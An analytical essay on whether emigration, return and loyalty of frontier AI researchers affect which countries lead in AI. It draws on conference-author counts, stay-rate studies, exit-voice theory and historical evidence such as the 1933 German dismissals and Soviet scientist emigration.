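# Whether talent flight and researcher loyalty shape which states lead in frontier AI

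## What it means for a state to lead in AI, and how researchers enter into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few thousand people can do that work. Most work at private companies, and many live outside the country where they grew up. Some states now try to attract them with money and easy visas, while others restrict their travel. Governments adopt both policies in the belief that where researchers go helps decide which country leads in AI.

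Talent flight is the usual name for a feared loss of talent in which so many researchers, or such skilled ones, leave a country that its research could be affected. Scientists change countries all the time, usually without affecting any country's standing, so a claim that departures changed which country is ahead needs a supporting argument and a definition of "ahead".

### Models, use and arms

A country can lead in AI by having the most capable model, by using AI most widely in its economy, or by having the best military AI. The same country need not lead in all three.

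The United States has the most capable models in late 2026, and China is close behind. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and 5 from South Korea. The size of China's gap depends on the measure. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. Arena ratings work much like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

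The American lead looks more solid when measured in months. In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It judged the model China's most capable to date but roughly eight months behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Ahmed (2026) wrote in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag might reach nine months. These figures can all be right, because two good models perform similarly on the everyday questions that many Arena voters ask, whereas the agency tested cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, where a stronger model can show a larger advantage. Neither a US agency nor a Chinese state newspaper is a disinterested judge. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins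 University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in a September interview with Chan and Castillo (2026) for *As the world debates the risks of AI*. The lead seems to be somewhere between a few months and nine months.

Which state leads in everyday use of AI is much less settled. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology rather than artificial general intelligence. They want AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and the national "AI Plus" programme exists to put it there. DW, the German broadcaster, described Chinese firms responding to American chip restrictions with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, which suits that aim. But a country could pursue wide use for years and still trail in it. Wide use also depends on a different workforce,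 made up of millions of ordinary engineers and managers in ordinary firms.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argued that the American lead in models is close to meaningless on the battlefield, because the lead lasts months, while armed forces need years to absorb a technology. It also quoted Carlos Perez, a security analyst, who said that China runs models it has not released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

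Talent flight among frontier researchers most directly affects who has the most capable model, which is what "leading" means here unless qualified. The main exception is researchers' refusal to do military work, which can hold back a state's armed forces without affecting its companies' models.

### Employer, visa, passport

Unlike the physicists who built nuclear weapons, most frontier AI researchers do not work for governments. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies made 87 by themselves and universities made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of them. The count covers models rather than researchers, but most of the researchers probably work at companies too.

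A researcher's tie to a state is usually indirect. The employer decides what the researcher works on, so the state has to influence the employer. A foreign researcher also needs a visa, which the host state can refuse and which often lapses when the job ends. The home state has leverage over its citizens abroad because it issues their passports and can revoke them, and because their parents may still live under its laws.

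A researcher's employer, visa and citizenship can tie them to different states. For example, a Chinese citizen might work at a company in San Francisco on a temporary work visa. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model this person co-authors counts as American. The US government controls the person's visa, and the Chinese government controls their passport. If they leave for a rival company across the street, their first employer loses a researcher but the United States does not.

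### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for leaving and staying comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, campaign or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people inside when they could leave, which gives voice a chance to work.

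Hirschman's best-known point is that easy exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private one, so the school loses the people who would have pushed hardest for improvement. Hirschman had seen a grimmer case himself. Heins (2020), in *Can refugee speak*, quotes him recalling that most young Jews, himself included, emigrated in the years after Hitler took power and left a severely weakened community behind. Hirschman wrote that effective protest would have been impossible even if they had stayed, but he suspected that the true origin of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* was "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

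In 1989, East Germans fled west in large numbers while many who remained protested in the major cities, and together the flight and the protest brought down the state. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, conceded that this differed from earlier experience, in which people had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the events closely, had already said that they contradicted Hirschman's model. The two groups were not allies at first. A Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that people who wanted to leave and people who wanted to stay had marched separately at a Leipzig demonstration. Those who wanted to leave used the slogan "we want out", while the others used "we're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman meant, among other things, "you won't get rid of us". Pfaff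 (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures set off the protests by giving discontented people a focal point.

When, then, does exit weaken voice and when does it help? Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, gives a tidy answer with a little game theory. Leaders and members divide a pie of size 1. If the members leave, they get qC and the leaders get qL, and these add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain from a deal. Members who have not organised face a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the leaders offer exactly qC, just enough to stop them going. Members who pay a cost *w* to organise can bargain, and the two sides split the gains evenly, which gives the members (1 + qC − qL)/2. Organising is therefore worth it only when

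*w* < (1 − qC − qL)/2.

Suppose members lose 0.2 by organising, and the leaders would keep 0.2 if everyone left. Members whose outside option is worth 0.2 get 0.2 if they stay silent and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if they organise, so they organise. If their outside option rises to 0.5, they get 0.5 by staying silent and 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 by organising, so they stay silent, though they are better off than before. The better outside option has increased their influence but removed their reason to use their voice. Once people have organised, however, a better outside option strengthens their bargaining position.

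The interesting term for AI is qL, what the leaders have left after a walkout. If the outside option stays at 0.5 but a walkout would leave the leaders with nothing, organising yields 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, and the members speak up again. People have more reason to organise when their organisation cannot replace them. Whether this is true of frontier researchers is an empirical question, and the answer affects both their power over a state and the harm they do by leaving it.

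Gehlbach's model is limited by its assumption that members are identical and fully informed, which means leaders always offer just enough to keep them and nobody leaves. Real researchers differ greatly in how much their departure would matter. A better outside option also doesn't explain by itself why East Germans organised in 1989. If Pfaff is right about the focal point, the flight also made organising easier, which in the model is a fall in *w*. A few thousand specialists who know one another from conferences and old jobs probably face a low *w* to begin with.

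In AI, exit includes talent flight, but also the much more common move between companies in the same country. Voice is dissent, meaning open objection by researchers who stay in their jobs. They might oppose a military contract or push for a safety norm, which is a shared expectation among AI developers about testing, disclosure or limits on use. Refusal means declining to do a piece of work or resigning to avoid doing it. It doesn't fit neatly into either category, since a public resignation over a weapons project, for example, is both exit and voice.

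Loyalty is the least clearly defined of Hirschman's terms. Gehlbach separates a reluctance to leave, which makes exit less attractive, from a commitment to improve the organisation, which makes voice easier. Members who are merely reluctant to leave end up worse off, because leaders can take advantage of them. In the model, this reluctance has the same effect as an exit control (a state rule or practice that stops people leaving or makes them ask permission), because both only lower qC. Under the same inequality, leaders have a reason to be cautious about preventing exit, since people who cannot leave will settle for less but are more likely to organise.

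Statistics on where researchers work don't show why they stay. The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work in that country. The stay rate is the share of foreign researchers trained or employed in a country who are still there some years later. Either can be high because of voluntary alignment, where researchers work for a state's aims because they share them or find the terms attractive. A high retention rate can also result from coercive retention, which means keeping researchers in a country or programme through exit controls, threats or punishment. The difference may show up only in how well people work.

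### From one departure to a change of rank

For talent flight to change which state leads, four things have to happen in order: a person moves or refuses, a team's output changes, the country's capability changes, and its rank changes. The chain can fail at any step.

Losing a researcher doesn't reduce a team's output if colleagues can take over the work. That is least likely when the researcher is a star scientist, someone in the top few percent of a field by output or citations, or holds much of the team's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and never write down. Secrecy makes departures matter more, because a rival may be able to learn about unreleased training code only by hiring someone who has seen it. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. But a company may be able to make up for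 lost researchers with more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. A researcher's refusal to do a task likewise fails to stop it if a willing colleague takes over.

If leading in AI means having the best model, a country's position depends on its best company, and if that company's team weakens, the country falls back only as far as its second-best company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading frontier companies in the US with a changing group of dozens in China. If that picture is right, both countries are partly protected against the loss of any one team, and China's protection is spread across more companies. Neither country is protected against a loss that affects all its companies at once, such as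 one caused by a visa ban or a general loss of trust in the government.

A state may lose enough researchers to slow its progress and still keep its rank. A leader that is eight months ahead stays ahead if departures delay it by six weeks. If those researchers move to the main rival and speed it up by another six weeks, the gap narrows by about three months. If they move to a third country, the leader is delayed just as much but the rival gains nothing. Returnees, researchers who trained or worked abroad and went back to their country of origin, often move from the leader to its main rival, which slows the leader and speeds up the rival. Departures can also affect safety without changing the ranking, for instance if the people who leave a laboratory are the ones who used to insist on testing.

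### Why correlation misleads

The countries with the most strong AI researchers also make the strongest models, but this is weak evidence that the researchers are the cause. Strong laboratories also attract researchers, and money pays for both. The Next Web put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's, which would help explain why the United States leads in models and attracts talent, even if individual researchers were easy to replace.

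Trends within one country can understate how much the arrival of researchers matters. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, yet American companies still lead. They may still lead because a country can rely for years on the people it already has, and nobody knows how far ahead the United States would be if arrivals had not fallen.

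People who leave also differ from those who stay, which makes a simple comparison misleading. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified East German emigration applications. Active opponents of the regime were more likely to get permission to leave, though also more likely to be punished for asking, and professionals were less likely to get it. A historian who measured how much emigration hurt the state by studying those who left with permission would miss many of the people the state most wanted to keep, because it had not let them go.

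A natural experiment, an outside event that changes one factor for some groups but not others, avoids some of these problems and lets researchers estimate that factor's effect. The classic case in the history of science is Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish professors from 1933. Some university departments lost many of their members and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how promising the departments were. Researchers estimate the effect by comparing how the two groups changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department that lost professors went from 20 papers a year to 15, while similar departments that lost nobody went from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of the dismissals is seven lost papers a year, not five, because the department would presumably have grown like the others if it had kept its professors.

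The method's weak points are its assumptions that the untouched departments show what would have happened to the others and that the event changed only one thing. Governments that drive out scientists are often cutting budgets or preparing for war in the same years. Comparisons between departments under one government are therefore more reliable than comparisons between countries, because those departments all went through the same budgets and the same war.

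## Where top AI researchers train, work and move

To work out what a country loses when AI researchers leave, analysts first need to know where researchers are, but no public register lists the people who build frontier AI, and companies rarely publish staff lists. Most counts therefore start with researchers who have papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. Their names and employers are public, and the conference rejects most submissions. This makes them a convenient sample of strong researchers, though perhaps a poor sample of those who build the best models.

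### Ten thousand conference authors

The largest of these counts is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo ran for the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences before it closed. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors, about 40 percent, from first degree to current employer, and counted the country of the first degree as each person's origin. The career data come from OpenReview, the website where authors submit their papers and enter their own histories. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the profiles and people checked the results.

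In 2025, 41 percent of these researchers worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, 46 percent worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. China's share of first degrees rose from 46 to 57 percent over the same period, while the American share fell from 20 to 13 percent. China retained 69 percent of its graduates, up from 57 percent in 2022. The American rate was 89 percent.

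Multiplying a country's share of first degrees by its retention rate gives the part of the world total that it both trained and kept. For China this is 0.57 × 0.69, or about 39 of its 41 points, so almost none of its researchers took their first degrees abroad. For the United States it is 0.13 × 0.89, or about 12 of its 34 points, so about two thirds of its researchers took their first degrees abroad. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제, printed the study's raw counts, which match these results: 118 of the 4,174 researchers in China took their first degree elsewhere, against 2,300 of the 3,514 in the United States. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for two other places.

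| | Share of first degrees | Retention rate | Share working there | Of those, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.4% | 68.7% | 40.6% | 3% |
| United States | 13.3% | 88.7% | 34.2% | 65% |
| South Korea | 5.7% | 77.2% | 4.7% | about 7% |
| Europe (without the UK) | 6.4% | 60.1% | 6.9% | about 44% |

The two leading countries are therefore vulnerable in different ways. The United States keeps nearly all the researchers it trains as undergraduates but trains few of the people it needs, so it would suffer most if foreigners stopped coming. China recruits almost no one from abroad and is more vulnerable to researchers leaving, since 1,847 of its graduates in the sample, nearly a third, work in other countries.

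On this measure, the growing tendency of Chinese graduates to stay at home changed which country leads. In 2022, 57 percent of them worked in China and 32 percent in the United States. By 2025, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. If those percentages had stayed at their 2022 levels, with everyone else unchanged, the United States would still have come first in 2025, with a share of about 40 percent to China's 34 percent. The shift accounts for about half of the 12-point fall in the American share. The other half has more to do with who writes the papers, because authors with American and Indian first degrees both made up a smaller part of the conference than before.

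Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons for the higher retention: jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find, and American visa restrictions have made it harder for Chinese graduate students to enter the United States. Ma also told The News International that pay at leading Chinese companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's (*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). The data can't separate these causes, because a student who wanted to go to Stanford but couldn't get a visa is counted the same way as one who preferred Beijing. The exit rules China introduced in September 2026 came too late to affect the figures.

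China does not yet have the best models. A country can overtake others in the number of conference authors and still be months behind at the frontier, either because other inputs matter more or because today's authors will have most of their effect later.

### People in place and people on the move

Ma and Yang write that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These are cumulative totals based on where each person earned their first degree and where they work now, so a move from Beijing to California in 2003 counts the same as one in 2025. The American figure is the 2,300 people who trained elsewhere and now work in the United States, minus the 155 who trained there and now work elsewhere. The Chinese figure, calculated the same way, is 118 minus 1,847. As an illustration, if the 2,300 had arrived in the United States evenly over 20 years,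 the inflow would have been 115 people a year.

The study's most widely repeated number has the same problem. For every American-trained researcher in China there were 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. When someone studies in Beijing, works in California for ten years and then goes home, the method records a Chinese first degree and a Chinese employer, the same as for a person who never left. Returnees, whom American politicians worry about most, therefore don't appear in the ratio, and they raise China's retention rate. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) nevertheless presented the ratio in terms of people making "the opposite journey", and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) called it a "reverse move". Both descriptions suggest that the ratio tracks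 movement in both directions.

The ratio also depends on very few people, so a few dozen individual decisions could explain its fall from 46 to 30. The raw counts imply about 1,250 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States and only about 40 American-trained researchers in China. The smaller 2022 sample included about ten American-trained researchers in China.

Counts of where researchers are also change slowly. IANS noted that many of the researchers in the study probably decided years ago to study or work in America, before the latest visa restrictions and research funding cuts. Those policies could already be deterring many students without much effect on a 2025 author list.

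Measuring recent changes requires data on actual moves. The best-known figure of this kind is the 89 percent fall since 2017 that Stanford HAI reported. The headline describes arrivals in the United States, but the underlying data, from a company called Zeki, measure net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a 12-month rolling average. American net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so the United States was still gaining people, but far fewer.

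Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals hardly change. If the 89 percent refers to this series, the 2017 value was about 236. With invented numbers, 1,000 arrivals and 764 departures would give a net flow of 236, while 900 arrivals and 874 departures would give 26. Net flow would have fallen 89 percent although arrivals fell only 10 percent. The real figures may be quite different, but the drop in arrivals can't be calculated from net flow alone. On that reading, net flow was also higher in 2022 than in 2017, and most of the fall came after 2022 rather than steadily over the whole period.

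A more serious limitation is that Zeki only identifies talent outside China. Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country therefore leaves out China, the one country that might have more. Moves between the United States and China may also be missing or incomplete. The figure is decent evidence that the American balance with the rest of the world has worsened sharply since 2022, but weak evidence about the balance with China.

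### Following the same people

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers from MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors. All 100 had a first degree from China and did their research at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

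That is a loss of a little over 2 percent a year, during a period that included the pandemic, long visa delays and considerable official suspicion towards Chinese scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang put the historical stay rate for Chinese students who came for doctorates at around 90 percent, so these researchers stayed at a similar rate to earlier ones. But the sample is only 100 researchers, so by the usual margin of error, the stay rate for the wider group could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

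Six years may also be too short. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, a small data project on people with doctorates in the field, puts the typical return at seven to ten years. Some of the 2019 group had already been in the United States for a long time, but the younger ones may not yet have reached the point when people tend to go home. A head count also gives every departure equal weight. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies (one was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI), two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

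Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) started instead with people who had already worked on leading Chinese models. They traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven foundational papers, including the April 2026 paper on its V4 model. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on where the other 85 have worked, the share for all 356 is between 41 and 65 percent.

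China can staff a leading laboratory largely with people who have never worked or studied abroad, though some of DeepSeek's researchers have done so. The careers Johnston and Zegart found are hard to reconcile with Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which described DeepSeek's January 2025 model as the work of a team "entirely educated in China". Foreign experience seems more common among the company's core researchers. Of the 31 people who signed all seven papers, only ten had wholly Chinese careers. The 80 authors who had held an American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations each, while the median for all authors was 681. A few highly cited researchers can pull an average far above a median, so the real difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but Johnston and Zegart judge this the most accomplished group in the pool.

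Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and conclude that American institutions train researchers who leave. The figure gives little support to that conclusion, because everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company. Someone who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed at Google would not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is the appropriate one for estimating how many people go back, and it puts the share at one in ten. Johnston and Zegart's shows how much a Chinese laboratory can gain from the few who do. Their finding that a longer stay in America did not predict who remained there is also weak, since only 13 people in the sample had spent five or more years in the country.

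### How the United States keeps its researchers and loses share

The 87 percent stay rate covers only researchers who had already settled in the United States, so it is consistent with a 12-point fall in the American share. The share also depends on everyone who has entered the field since, most of whom trained in China and more and more of whom remain there.

In a hypothetical group of 100 Chinese-trained authors in 2022, 32 would work in the United States, based on the proportion in Ma and Yang's data. At the departure rate Sheehan and Zhuang measured, about 30 of the 32 would still be there three years later. If the number of Chinese-trained authors doubled to 200 in that time, the 2025 proportion of 21 percent would put 42 in the United States, including 12 of the 100 newcomers. The United States would have kept 94 percent of the people it had and would employ more Chinese-trained researchers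 than before, but it would have attracted only about one in eight of the new ones, compared with one in three of the original group.

The doubling is hypothetical, and conference authors change from year to year, but the trend is clear. Among NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees, 56 percent were at American institutions in 2019, 32 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang already suspected from the earlier figures that more of these researchers were choosing not to come to the United States at all.

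The United States' share of top AI researchers has fallen mainly because China trains and employs so many more people at home. Few established researchers have left the United States, so "talent flight" is the wrong name for most of the change so far. This kind of loss should take longer to affect American models than a wave of departures would. A student who stays in Beijing in 2025 might otherwise have been a senior researcher in California in 2035, but that decision leaves California's current teams intact.

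### How far the counts can be trusted

These studies use first degrees as a rough guide to nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college at MIT counts as American, and if she later takes a job in Shanghai, she counts as an American moving to China. Some of the 40 or so American-trained researchers in China are probably Chinese citizens who went home. For the same reason, the two-thirds figure for the United States probably understates its dependence on people born abroad.

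Missing people matter more for the ranking. Ma and Yang included only authors with complete career histories, which excluded 15,397 of the 25,677. Researchers fill in their profiles voluntarily, and the rate may differ between countries or between universities and companies. China leads by 660 people among the traced authors. That lead would disappear if the American share of the untraced authors were 4.3 percentage points higher than the Chinese share. There is no particular reason to think it is, but a lead this small in a non-random sample deserves some caution. The growth in China's share since 2022 is large enough to be a safer finding.

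Comparing editions is difficult because two sets of figures for 2022 are in circulation. Ma and Yang give the United States 46 percent and China 27 percent of researchers in that year, but Sheehan and Zhuang cite the figures from the original 2022 edition as 42 and 28 percent. The difference is minor for the main trend, but it determines whether another of Ma and Yang's findings holds. They find that Chinese-trained researchers have become a larger part of the American workforce despite the tension between the two countries, rising from 32 to 36 percent. But the figure that circulated at the time, as in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, was 38 percent, which would mean the share has fallen slightly. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put American- and Chinese-trained researchers together at 75 percent of top talent in American institutions,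 while the 2025 counts put them at 70 percent. It is therefore unclear whether America now relies more or less on Chinese-trained researchers.

Different teams also get different answers for the same conference. The Economist found that half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had begun in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, while Ma and Yang's figure is 57 percent. Counts that use broader definitions of an AI researcher differ much more, and are hard to interpret without knowing who qualifies. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), cites the research-data company Digital Science's count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Zeki's data, which Stanford HAI uses, contain 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States.

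### Researchers who stop publishing

The main weakness of conference data is that frontier companies publish little about their best work. Companies make nearly all the notable models, but universities dominate NeurIPS. In 2022 Google had more NeurIPS authors in the sample than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University held the top two places, Google had dropped to seventh, and no other company was in the top ten. Google has continued to do AI research since 2022, so its drop more plausibly reflects a change in what its researchers publish or in how many academics attend.

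Employment records make it possible to track researchers after they stop publishing. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked academic publications to US Census data on who employs whom, and tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that industry increasingly draws younger and foreign-born researchers. Pay is one obvious reason, since the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. The study also found that people who move to industry publish less and patent more, and that rising pay has coincided with a shift towards large, established firms.

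Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to an academic post. NeurIPS authors are therefore a good sample of the people frontier companies might hire next, but a worse sample of their current staff.

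This biases the comparison between countries. When a professor in California joins a secretive company in San Francisco, the United States may lose a conference author without losing a researcher. The same happens in China, but DeepSeek, at least, still publishes papers on its main models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold much of the detail about theirs. The conference figures therefore probably understate the American share of frontier talent. Nobody has measured by how much, and the Census records can't show it because they cover only employment in the United States.

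The few counts of laboratory staff suggest that the conference average can also mislead about where a particular company's people come from. Among NeurIPS authors working in the United States, 36 percent have a first degree from a Chinese university. The Chinese article cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list showing that half of the original team at Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China. The three figures are based on different definitions, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap between the two companies. An American ban on hiring Chinese researchers would probably have hurt Meta's team far more than OpenAI's.

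## What a country loses when its scientists leave

AI researchers have not been moving between countries in large numbers for long enough to show what a country loses when they leave. The best evidence comes from older sciences, especially in Germany, where the government dismissed many of its best scientists from 1933 and Allied bombing wrecked many university buildings a few years later. Waldinger (2016) used both events in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing the buildings they worked in.

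### Dismissals and bombs

The dismissals began with a law of 7 April 1933 that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to be dismissed. Some people kept their posts at first, for instance because a close relative had died in the First World War, but the government ended these exemptions in 1935. By 1939 about 20 percent of all German academics had lost their positions (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, *Persecution and Escape*, 2023).

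According to a Progress Forum essay also titled *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger found that 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and 19 percent of mathematicians lost their posts. The head count understates the loss, because the dismissed physicists accounted for 64 percent of citations to pre-1933 physics papers, and the dismissed mathematicians for 61 percent in their field. The worst-hit departments lost up to 60 percent of their professors, and the share lost was unrelated to how many ardent Nazis a department had.

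The bombing was haphazard too, so whether a chemistry building burned had little to do with how good its chemists were. The Royal Air Force flew mostly at night, and only about one bomber in five got within five miles of its target. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities.

Waldinger followed German and Austrian departments from 1926 to 1980. In simplified form, his regression is

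*Y*(d, t) = *a*(d) + *b*(t) + *β*(t) × *D*(d) + *γ*(t) × *B*(d) + *e*(d, t).

*Y* is the output of department d in year t, *D* is the share of its scientists who lost their posts, and *B* is the share of its buildings destroyed by bombs. The term *a* accounts for the department's usual level of output, so that Göttingen's later output is compared with its own past rather than with a weaker university's. The term *b* accounts for whatever affected all departments in a given year, such as the war or a change in national funding, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficients *β* and *γ* measure how much further output fell in departments that lost more people or more buildings, respectively. Both can vary from year to year, so the regression shows whether output recovered. The figures from 1926 also make it possible to check whether the departments that would later lose people were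 already diverging from the others.

When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the affected departments were still behind in 1980, when the data end. Losing 10 percent of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. By 1970 the bombed departments had become more productive, perhaps because reconstruction had given them better laboratories. Waldinger's 2012 draft reported nearly the same short-run effects, 0.21 and 0.05.

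A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. If their output followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a drop of 0.05 would take it only to about the 48th. The effect of losing a tenth of the staff may seem mild because departments were small. Germany had fewer than 400 academic physicists in 1931, spread over a few dozen institutions, so a tenth of a department was often one person.

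The damage depended greatly on which scientist was lost. Losing one from the top 5 percent reduced a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, enough to move a median department down to between the 24th and the 5th percentile. The estimate is not very precise because there were so few such scientists. Eleven of the dismissed scientists in the data were Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein and Max Born.

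### Eight lost papers for every one

In a passage quoted in the Progress Forum essay, Waldinger also estimated that the affected departments lost 9,576 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980 because of the dismissals, about a third of what they would otherwise have produced. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 such papers in the same years, so the departments lost about 8.1 papers for each one the dismissed scientists published. The ratio for citations is smaller, about 5.9 (191,920 against 32,369). The departments lost 1,028 papers because of the bombing, roughly a ninth as many as they lost because of the dismissals.

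The multiplier can be large even if a good physicist does nothing to raise the output of colleagues, because a professorship continues after its holder retires. To use invented numbers, a professorship might produce two papers a year if held by strong physicists but only half a paper a year if held by weak ones. Over the 47 years to 1980, the difference is about 70 papers. If the dismissed professor had ten productive years left and wrote 20 papers abroad, the multiplier is 3.5, even though no colleague's work has suffered.

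Waldinger's earlier studies support this reading. In *Peer Effects in Science*, which he circulated in 2008 and published in 2012, he found no harm to the established scientists who kept their posts, even where they had lost outstanding colleagues in their own department. But in a 2010 study of doctoral students in mathematics, he found that those whom the dismissed professors left behind had weaker teachers and worse careers. A student whose department had professors one standard deviation better was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

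Waldinger told the data company Clarivate, in an interview for *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, that the quality of a department's hires also collapses once it loses its superstars, and does not recover. He suggested that the people who remain may be unable to recognise good candidates, or that good candidates may no longer want to come. The remedy depends on the reason, since outside advisers could help with the first problem and more money with the second.

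Departures can also lead to more departures. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933 and soon received letters from colleagues who needed a way out. He found a younger mathematician, Fritz John, a temporary place at Cambridge, then helped him get a permanent job in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York University. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern among Jewish academics as a whole. Someone with ten more former colleagues among the early émigrés was 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939, and tended to go where those colleagues had gone. These academics had lost their jobs and were in danger, so the figure doesn't carry over to an engineer choosing between two good offers. But a former colleague who can vouch for an applicant is probably just as useful to the engineer.

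The national total of 9,576 papers is less reliable than the comparison between departments. After 1933, a gifted young physicist who would have gone to Göttingen might have gone instead to a German department that lost nobody. Göttingen would then be one physicist down and the other department one up, so the regression would record a gap of two even though Germany had lost nothing. If many good candidates made that choice, the total is too high. The total is too low if the persecution put people off German universities in general, because the departments used for comparison would then have declined too. Comparing departments within one country can't settle this, because it can't detect an effect that falls equally on all of them.

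### Who gains among those who stay

Borjas and Doran (2015) point out in *Which Peers Matter?* that this limit applies to all studies of this kind. Their own study used the end of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. For most of its history, the Soviet Union had given scientists little chance to emigrate. Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 left after the collapse.

Those who left were unusually productive. They made up 8.6 percent of the mathematicians, but the study's averages imply that they had about 16 percent of the group's papers between 1982 and 1991 and 35 percent of the citations. The citation share may overstate their contribution, because the database counts only citations made after 2000, when they had already had a Western audience for years.

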